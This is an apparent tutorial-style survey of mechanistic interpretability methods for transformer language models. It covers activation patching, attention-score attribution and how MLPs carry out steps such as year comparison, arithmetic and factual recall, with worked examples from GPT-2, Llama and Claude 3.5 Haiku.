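Patching can go in either direction. Copying an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run removes information, which researchers call noising. Copying one from the normal run into the altered run adds information, which they call denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two components, A and B, why the results can differ:

| | Remove A or B from the normal run | Add A or B to the altered run |
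|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | Removing either one breaks the answer | Adding only one does nothing |
| Either A or B is enough | Removing only one does nothing | Adding either one restores the answer |

Removing information tests whether a component is necessary, and adding it tests whether the component is sufficient. Both results apply only to the chosen prompts. If two heads both bring "Mary" to the last position, each can look irrelevant when we remove them one at a time.

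A component that is sufficient to restore the answer may still depend on earlier steps. In another of their invented examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". The neuron's normal activation already contains what the head supplied, so restoring only the neuron restores the answer, and someone who stopped there would miss the head.

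### Measuring the effect

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead when the altered prompt has the opposite answer. If the difference is +3 on the normal prompt and −3 on the altered one, a patch that destroys all information about both names brings it to 0 and appears to restore half of the effect. Checking the two logits separately would help reveal this.

Probabilities also distort effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 27% to 73%, or from 0.2% to 1.5%, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is less sensitive than either logits or probabilities, because it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely.

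### An audit of single-head ablation

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines several of these choices in GPT-2 small. Each input was four random words followed by the first three again, and the model had to output the fourth. Huang set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn, selected the five with the largest effects on 100 examples, and measured their effects on 100 others.

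The audit began with a mistake in existing code. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side, 64 numbers per head, and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by the output matrix. To ablate one head, the code set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication, when each number already mixed contributions from all 12 heads. A correct ablation sets the head's own 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. The mistake is easy to miss because the vector has 768 numbers before and after the multiplication, so the program runs normally.

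Across the 144 heads, the wrong effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy because it could change on both tasks even when accuracy did not. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make the correct word much less likely without changing the model's first choice. On the second task, simple addition, the model got every sum wrong, so accuracy could not fall.

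On the held-out copying examples, ablating one of the five selected heads lowered this log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind produced a drop as large as the selected heads did (p = 0.001), so a lucky choice of heads does not explain the effect.

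It is much less clear whether these heads are specific to copying. Ablating them also made the correct sums less likely. The effect on copying was larger than the effect on sums by 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The selected heads in DistilGPT2 did pass this test (p = 0.001).

Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where setting an output to zero can disturb everything that follows. None of them is 5.5 or 6.9, the induction heads from the circuit for Mary and John, although the task requires that kind of copying. A head can therefore have a large effect that replicates even if its attention doesn't do the copying. Huang did not repeat the test with average or resampled outputs in place of zeros, which might have changed the ranking.

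### Patches that create an effect

Researchers also patch single directions within an activation, for example to find the signal that determines which name the name movers avoid. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. The hidden layer holds $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two hidden numbers equally. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This result is misleading if we take it to show where the network stores $x$, because the first number never affects the output and the second is always 0 in a normal run.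 The patch used the difference in the first number to give the second a value it never normally takes.

MLPs offer a lot of room for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's second matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions before it have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the layer-8 MLP to carry the order of the two names, then patched between prompts that differed only in that order. They report how much each patch lowered the logit difference:

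| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

A decrease above 100% means the average preference switched to the other name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without the disconnected part, but the direction in the MLP lost most of its own.

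Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects correct answers. In the copying network, the third hidden number does carry $x$, but they calculated that its direction keeps only 20% of its effect without the disconnected part. They also noted that the trained MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. More fundamentally, they consider such directions facts about how networks represent information, not illusions.

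The 20% figure depends on using a shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of the patch requires, the third number's direction keeps its full effect. But the misleading direction does too, because this network has a single output and so every connected part points the same way. We therefore can't tell from this toy network whether the test is reliable. On the 4.2% figure, Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so one of them can change the logit difference a lot without changing the predicted name.

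The comparison with the whole MLP does not depend on either dispute. Changing the order of the names changes all of the layer's activations together, and their combined effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Two directions in the layer may carry the signal and cancel each other out, which Wu and colleagues would consider worth discovering. But to explain why the model gave its answer, we need the net effect.

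### A procedure for testing one head

Suppose someone claims that a head's attention to X raised the score of Y.

1. Write a second prompt of the same length that changes X and as little else as possible. Record the logits of Y and the chosen wrong answer on both prompts.
2. Check the code by setting the head to zero. The attention layer's output should change by exactly the head's own output, and by nothing else.
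3. Run all four combinations of pattern and values from the two prompts. This shows whether the difference between the prompts acts through where the head attends, what it reads, or both. The claim predicts that new values under the original pattern will lower the score of Y relative to the wrong answer, and that most of this effect will come from X's position.
4. Patch in the other direction. If adding the information has an effect but removing it has none, look for another component that supplies the same information. If removing it has an effect but adding it has none, look for something else that the answer needs.
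5. Repeat the test on prompts that played no part in choosing the head, and compare it with random heads from the same layer. If the claim is that the head is specific to a task, include a second task that the model can do.
6. If the patch covered only a direction, patch the whole component too. If the whole component has little effect, do not credit the direction with the answer.

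## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Patching an attention pattern shows how the pattern affects the output, but not why the head produced that pattern. To check an explanation such as "the head attended to Mary because she is the one who hasn't been mentioned again", we have to look at the QK circuit and at what earlier layers wrote into the two vectors it compares.

### Graphs with frozen attention

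An attribution graph maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that people can often label, for example as "the current token is 'Sally'". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, using transcoders in place of the MLPs. They wanted the input to each feature to be an exact sum of contributions from earlier features. This requires every step between two features to be linear, so they froze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the real run.

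The resulting graphs show what the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has direct edges from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which shows that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The graph leaves out the main step, which is that "Sally" came after "Aunt" and the current token is "Aunt" again. If the text had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, the graph could not show why the model chose Sally over Bob.

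Whole words can also seem irrelevant in a graph. When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that the word acted mainly through attention patterns, an effect the graph leaves out. They wrote that in many cases this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

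*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added the missing explanation of why a head attends where it does four months later. Its method, QK attribution, relies on the score before the softmax being bilinear, which means that the score is linear in the query-side vector if we fix the key-side vector, and vice versa.

The first step is to write each residual vector as a sum of features. For this they used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a vector from a few active features out of a very large set. If feature $a$ has direction $d_a$ and activation $f_a(i)$ at position $i$, then

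$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + c + e_i$$

where $c$ is a constant and $e_i$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, (d_a W_Q)\cdot(d_b W_K) \;+\; \text{terms with } c \text{ or } e$$

Each term in the sum combines one feature at the attending position with one at the attended position. The terms add up exactly to the score, so we can sort them by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 terms, so the method is useful only if a few of them account for most of the score.

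A large term does not necessarily explain the attention weight, because positions compete in the softmax. Suppose that a head at the second "Aunt" gives these scores to two earlier names:

| Query feature and key feature | "Sally" | "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" and "this is a name" | 4 | 4 |
| "Current token is 'Aunt'" and "follows 'Aunt'" | 3 | 0 |
| Score | 7 | 4 |

The first pair contributes most to Sally's score, but it adds the same amount to Bob's and so has no effect on the choice between them. The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

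$$\ln\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

Here the difference is 3, so Sally gets about 20 times as much attention as Bob, entirely because of the second pair. If we compare Sally with an attention sink at the first token, which is not a name, the first pair also matters. When we explain a pattern, we should therefore state which other position we are comparing with.

Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they had to search by hand for the terms that kept attention away from other positions. The distance between two tokens can also change a score, even if no feature represents that distance, because many current models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position.

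### Which heads carried an edge

A score decomposition for one head is only worth reading if that head mattered for the output. Kamath and colleagues measured this with head loadings, which divide each edge of an attribution graph among the heads that carried it. Take a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer. The loading of head $h$ is

$$f_s(j)\, f_t(i)\; a^h_{ij}\,\big(d_s W_V^h W_O^h \cdot d_t\big)$$

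This is like a head's direct contribution to the logit difference from one position, except that the effect is on a feature in the next layer instead of on two logits.

The features have to be in adjacent layers because the number of possible routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through any of 12 heads or skip them all, so five layers give 13⁵ (about 371,000) routes. With features at every layer, each route along an edge passes through only one head, although several heads may still work in parallel.

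The earlier graphs used transcoders to make the steps through the MLPs linear. With sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, those steps stay non-linear, and the edges through them come from gradients that may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues accepted this limitation because the alternatives they tried left more of the activations unexplained.

### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

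For the Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their scores came from one kind of match that favours any name and another that favours names of aunts and uncles. The token "Sally" does not by itself indicate that she is an aunt. Another set of heads had supplied that information by attending from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". Their scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side and "title before a name" features on the key side, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr."

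To test the account, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key at "Sally", but only in these heads' QK circuits. The values did not change, so any effect had to come through the attention patterns. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

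They probably had to change so many heads because others started attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. The experiment is good evidence that the feature caused the heads as a group to attend to "Sally", but it doesn't show that any one head did so for that reason alone.

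A head often attends to a token for more than one reason. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaces "Aunt Sally", the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Features for "Mary" on the query side matched features for "the token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides separately matched each other. Pairs that combined a "Mary" feature with an aunt-or-uncle feature contributed little. The heads also tended to attend to names, whatever the query.

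In the second case, the model was asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The older graph had traced the answer "B" to the token "B". QK attribution showed that the heads responsible attended to positions with a "correct answer" feature. They did so to some degree in any context, and more strongly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues report that reducing this feature in the keys at option B and adding it at A or C confirmed the mechanism.

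The account still doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, which happened at an earlier position and layer than the attention. The "correct answer" feature drew on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but the parts that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct obscured how information from the question reached that feature.

Sometimes a model's answer depends on which heads attend to a token. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for the two prompts had similar inputs from the "banana" token, but different heads carried them. In one set of heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. In another set, the effects were reversed. When Kamath and colleagues reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these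 heads, attention moved from the first set to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An analysis that froze the attention patterns would not show this comparison between the color and the banana.

### A wrong reason behind a right pattern

In the sentence about Mary and John, head 9.9 attends to "Mary" because earlier heads have signalled that "John" is a repeat. Wang and colleagues found that part of this signal concerns position, but did not work out what that part encodes. One would probably guess that it records the position of the first "John" or its distance from the second.

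Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to split the output of attention layer 5, which contains one of the induction heads, into features. Three features at the repeated name had most of the effect, and all three seemed to depend on the word "and". One was active when the name had earlier come after "and", and the other two were active when it had come before "and".

They then tested the idea without autoencoders by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names and extra filler text, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The average logit difference kept about 93% of its value, measured against the value with those outputs set to zero. When they changed only the word "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. The position signal therefore depends mostly on "and". The 43% that was kept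 may come from other signals, such as the identity of the repeated name.

The same features also change what the S-inhibition heads do. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name first appears after "and", and their signal makes head 9.9 attend less to the name in that position. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the signal makes it attend more to the name after "and". Head 9.9 attends to "Mary" in both prompts. The explanation that it avoids the place where "John" first appeared would predict both patterns correctly, but would fail when the names are joined by "alongside".

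### Signals that cause attention

QK attribution depends on the features that an autoencoder happens to learn. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, instead took directions from the head's own weights. A singular value decomposition writes the product of the query and key matrices as a sum of paired directions, $u_k$ for the query side and $v_k$ for the key side, each pair with a strength $\sigma_k$:

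$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(x_j\cdot v_k)$$

There are at most $d_h$ terms, so at most 64 for a head in GPT-2 small. An earlier component can influence the head's attention only by writing along these directions.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They treat each combination of one earlier component and one direction as a candidate signal. They rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. They take the removed signals as the explanation. A signal that raises all scores equally has no effect on the weight, so the explanation leaves it out. The method therefore accounts for competition between positions more directly than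 a list of score terms does.

Repeating this for every head involved gives a circuit for a single prompt, without patching. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the 2025 version. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. Head 9.9 received very different signals in the two groups. When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", which fits well with the finding about "and". When the right name came first, the labels were vaguer and referred to parallel or repeated structure.

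A language model wrote these labels, and another judged whether they fitted each text. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its label significantly more often on texts that activated the signal strongly than on random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is easy to pass, since a label can be too broad and still fit the strongly activating texts more often than random ones. The method also can't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, only that the MLP wrote it.

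### Testing a suspected reason

If we already suspect a reason, we can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match the query in some respect with keys that do not, while keeping everything else as equal as possible:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

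The part common to both averages cancels, so $\Delta C$ keeps the interactions that depend on the match. Its singular vectors give the directions involved, and the number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the match uses.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, some heads attend to list items of a requested category, such as fruit, and use a single dimension for each category. In prompts that assign objects to boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and end with a question about where one object is, some heads find the right box partly by the box's place in the order, which uses two or three dimensions, and partly by the object's identity, which uses nine or ten.

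Lee and colleagues tested whether the directions matter by exchanging these parts of the keys between the right box and a randomly chosen wrong one. Exchanging either part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging the parts of the keys along random directions had a negligible effect. Some attention stayed on the right box, and some also stayed in place in the category task, so the heads must use other information as well.

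The method needs no autoencoder, and it shows how much of each score the suspected reason leaves unexplained. But someone has to think of the reason first. For example, the method could have confirmed that GPT-2 uses the position of a name relative to "and" only if someone had already thought to test for that.

### One reason spread over several heads

All of these methods explain one head at a time, which can mislead if several heads share a computation. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs of such sharing in an 18-layer model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer, in which each feature could combine the patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

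Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with many smaller units. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained about 32,000 units to reproduce the output of each 32-head layer in Llama-3.1-8B, with only 128 active at each token (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). Each unit writes along a single direction, so it is easier to label than a head. For "36+62=", three units brought enough information to the last position to identify the first number as 36: one that it was between 27 and 43, one that it ended in 4, 5 or 6, and one that it ended in 6, 7 or 8.

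About a quarter of the units corresponded to computations spread over several of the original heads. In Pythia-160M, one unit that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on two heads.

Lorsa simplifies what attention moves more than why it attends where it does. Its units' queries and keys have as many dimensions as those of the original heads, because reducing them lowered performance. The units' attention patterns therefore still need explaining, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the main query and key features for each Lorsa unit in its attribution graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. Lorsa units are also trained to match the layer's output, not its attention patterns. A unit's pattern may therefore have different causes from the original heads' patterns, so any explanation taken from it needs to be tested in the original model.

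*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's own weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the originals, so it doesn't need a substitute. The split is trained to favour parts of which only a few are needed on any input, while the rest can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Each attention score is then a sum of contributions, one from each pair of a query part and a key part.

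This method was applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. One of its heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and would normally be called a previous-token head. But removing a single query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head in that layer that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query parts made no visible difference. Attention to recent tokens is therefore part of a computation that several heads share.

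Another pair of parts causes verbs such as "is" to attend to an earlier "it", even when that "it" is in a previous sentence and unrelated to the verb. Bushnaq and colleagues call this an overzealous detector. Someone who tested only sentences like "It is raining" could easily conclude that the model had found the verb's subject. A few prompts with an unrelated "it" are enough to rule out that explanation.

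### One head with several roles

An explanation that holds on one prompt may also cover only part of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head across a large body of text and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had studied one of the model's heads because it helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The head also attends between the pieces of long words, and between the two tokens of a year, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly between the two tokens only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed that limit.

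They also returned to a head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions, and found that none of the texts that activated it most contained such questions. The head also helped choose a label for the sentiment of a text and follow dialogue between two speakers. In each case it copied content that earlier layers had marked as relevant. Their best guess is that this copying is the head's one general role, but they examined only a handful of examples and could not describe the role precisely enough to test it on all texts.

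A third head attends between place names in a pattern that was hard to understand from ordinary text. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This is consistent with the head's queries and keys, because a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities and was almost unrelated to the keys of cities in other countries.

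But many of the texts that activated the head did not clearly fit this rule. In one text, about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied Zambia-related features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. When they substituted 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. So the head seems to have responded to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia, even though the word "a" does not itself refer to Zambia.

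## Finding the steps that happen in the MLPs

We can know what a head moved, what effect that had and why the head attended where it did, and still miss the step that produced the answer. An MLP may have carried out that step, and attention patterns don't show what MLPs compute. The MLP can act before the head, at the position the head read from, or after it, on the vector the head wrote into. In the second case, the head delivered only the inputs to the MLP's computation.

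### Comparing years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit ending above 32 makes sense. They scored the model by the total probability of the endings above 32 minus that of the other endings. It averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts, where 100% is perfect.

Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last position to "32". When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, the score of the start year, "32", rose most. The heads copy "32", which is a wrong answer, so their attention to it doesn't by itself explain why the model answered "41".

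To find what turns "32" into a range of later years, they used path patching with a second prompt whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally raises the years after 32 then raises the years after 01, which lowers the score. They patched each MLP's direct path to the logits separately from its paths through later MLPs:

| MLP layer | Fall in score, direct path | Fall in score, through later MLPs |
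|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLPs 9 and 10 wrote vectors that raised the scores of years after the start year. MLP 11, the last one, raised the scores of roughly the next 50 years. MLP 8 affected the output mostly through the later MLPs, so a list of direct contributions would understate its role.

When only the paths through the seven heads and four MLPs received the original prompt, the score was still 72.7%. When those components received the 01 prompt and everything else received the original, the score fell to −36.6%.

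No single neuron can compute this comparison, because a neuron only scales a fixed output vector, while the set of correct years changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10 together approximate it.

Attention to "32" also doesn't show which comparison the model makes. For "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 uses the same circuit and predicts a later one.

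### Arithmetic

Attention and MLPs divide the work in the same way when a model does sums. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) asked the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They replaced each attention and MLP output, at every position, with the corresponding output from a question with different numbers. At the last position, attention mattered most in layers 11 to 18, and MLPs around layer 20.

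This order suggests that attention brings the numbers and the MLPs add them, but attention might instead bring the finished answer. To check, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Because the answer is the same, replacing a component that carries it should change little, but replacing one that carries the operands should still disturb the model. The effect of the MLPs around layer 20 dropped sharply, while attention mattered most in the same layers as before. The MLPs therefore seem to produce the answer. This control works for any task where different inputs have the same answer.

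Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) studied those MLPs in Llama-3-8B, using prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Few heads mattered, and each brought information from one operand or the operator to the last position. They trained classifiers to read the answer from the residual vector at each layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, where all the important components were MLPs.

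About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour. Many of them follow simple rules. One activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. This rule is too broad to pick out 158 by itself, but many overlapping rules together can. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule, though a match required only 60% overlap between the prompts the rule predicted and those that activated the neuron.

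How little attention the model needs became clearer when Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, restricted it in Llama-3-8B. For sums of three numbers, they made three changes:

1. After the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. The vector could then carry no information about the other numbers.
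2. In layers 15 and 16 (counting from zero), they let the last position attend to every token, while the others could attend only to themselves and the first token.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, they let the last position, too, attend only to itself and the first token.

The restricted model still gave the right answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the full model got right. Three heads in layers 15 and 16 each attended to a different operand. A plot of them would look like a complete explanation, yet 15 layers of processing followed in which no new information about the numbers arrived. (Attention to a position itself can still transform its vector, so the experiment does not assign all of that processing to the MLPs.)

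The result depends on the format. The full model answered more than 99% of prompts correctly when the same kinds of sums appeared in word problems and Python code, but the restricted model kept at most 2% of those correct answers. Those prompts need tokens to exchange information earlier, so an explanation found on bare sums may not cover them.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the newest work in this line, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found an intermediate result that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. An attention pattern could show that the model read "six" and "August", but not that it used the number 14.

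Feucht and colleagues trained a small subspace of the residual stream to carry the starting month and copied it between prompts. Copying "October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to "December". This worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and patching the answer itself worked instead.

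They also copied the result of month questions into prompts of the form "a+b=". With the result from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114), and never a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the copied result gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many of those errors must have arisen after the addition, when the model converted the sum to a month.

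Makelov and colleagues showed that trained subspaces can have effects through routes that a model does not normally use. Ablating neurons directly gives a separate check. Feucht and colleagues used the subspace to select 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group narrows down the answer differently.

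Nikankin and colleagues needed 200 neurons per layer, rather than 28, because they reduced all the middle and late MLPs at once, while Feucht and colleagues left every other layer intact. So the 28 neurons account for most of what one layer contributes to addition, but they are not enough to add on their own.

### Recalling facts

When a model recalls a fact, an important MLP step can come before the head reads anything. Meng and colleagues studied this in 2022 with a form of denoising. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes how they added noise to the subject's embeddings, then restored some of the normal activations to see which ones brought back the answer.

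In models like the ones they studied, early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token have a large effect. Geva and colleagues built on this by describing three stages. First, the MLPs add facts about the subject to its vector. Then information about the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads there read out the requested fact. For "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" may therefore already contain something about Apple when the last position attends to it, but an attention heatmap labels that position only "Music" and doesn't show what the MLPs added.

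The early MLP site also appears in newer models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found it in all four models it tested, two of which were of this kind. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored different parts of another such model, LLaDA-8B. Restoring the early MLPs gave a recovery score of 0.917, compared with 0.967 for the MLPs of all layers and at most 0.389 for attention alone. Attention in the first layer still contributed, because restoring it together with the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 gave 0.943, as much as restoring the whole early block, and neither reached that score alone.

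For Qwen, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a smaller effect from attention than from the main MLP site, whereas *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that early attention plays the leading role. These results may conflict because the methods or model versions differ, so a Qwen model needs its own test.

Some facts also depend on a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where changing the year to 2020 changes the answer from Real Madrid to Juventus. It studied four models with seven or eight billion parameters, on prompts that the models answered correctly.

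Blocking attention from the player's name to the year in early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right club. So did blocking attention from the last position to the year in middle and later layers. The year therefore reaches the answer by two routes, one of which changes the vector at the player's name. When Niwa and colleagues copied that vector from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt, the 2010 club's score rose and the 2020 club's fell, while the scores of the player's other clubs changed little. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the vector held something specific to the player in that year.

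On the other route, attention moves the year itself to the last position, where MLPs in the upper layers use it to make a particular club more likely. The model used both routes on most prompts. So attention to "2010" can be necessary for the answer "Real Madrid" even though the head moves only the year.

### Objections to a single location

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers where this kind of tracing locates a fact are often not the best ones to edit to change it, so we can't safely conclude that a fact is stored in the MLP with the largest effect.

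Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* which layers the subject's vector has to pass through. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which they could hold the vector at "Angela Merkel" fixed and still get "German". Then they skipped as many earlier layers as possible. In each skipped layer, they put activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so that later positions could not read anything about Merkel there.

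For most facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, more than one layer was necessary, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that was enough, though the alternatives ran deeper and used more layers than the sets the search found first. This is strong evidence against a single storage location. It is weaker evidence about which layers the model normally uses, because a model may use an alternative set only when the usual one is disabled. The experiment skipped whole layers, including attention, so it does not show how much of each step an MLP performed.

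Hochman and colleagues suggest that editing a layer works when it interrupts a necessary transformation, whether or not the fact is stored there. When explaining an output, it is therefore safer to say that an MLP performs a needed step at a given position than to say that it stores the fact.

### How to locate an MLP step

One sign of a step in the MLPs that the attention patterns miss is that the heads' direct contributions add up to much less than the logit difference. Another is that a head's output favours the attended token instead of the answer, as with "32". Other signs are that the answer becomes readable only several layers after the last important head, or that it changes with the operator although the heads still attend to the same operands.

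You can start looking for the step by listing each head's and each MLP's direct contribution at the last position. This list can understate MLPs that act mainly through other MLPs, as MLP 8 does in the year task, so you also need to patch the MLPs by layer and position. The patching uses two kinds of second prompt, one that changes the answer and one that changes the inputs but not the answer. An MLP that matters only with the first kind probably carries the result.

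In a mixture-of-experts model, which MLPs process each token also depends on the input. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) therefore tests patching the whole block separately from patching one expert's contribution.

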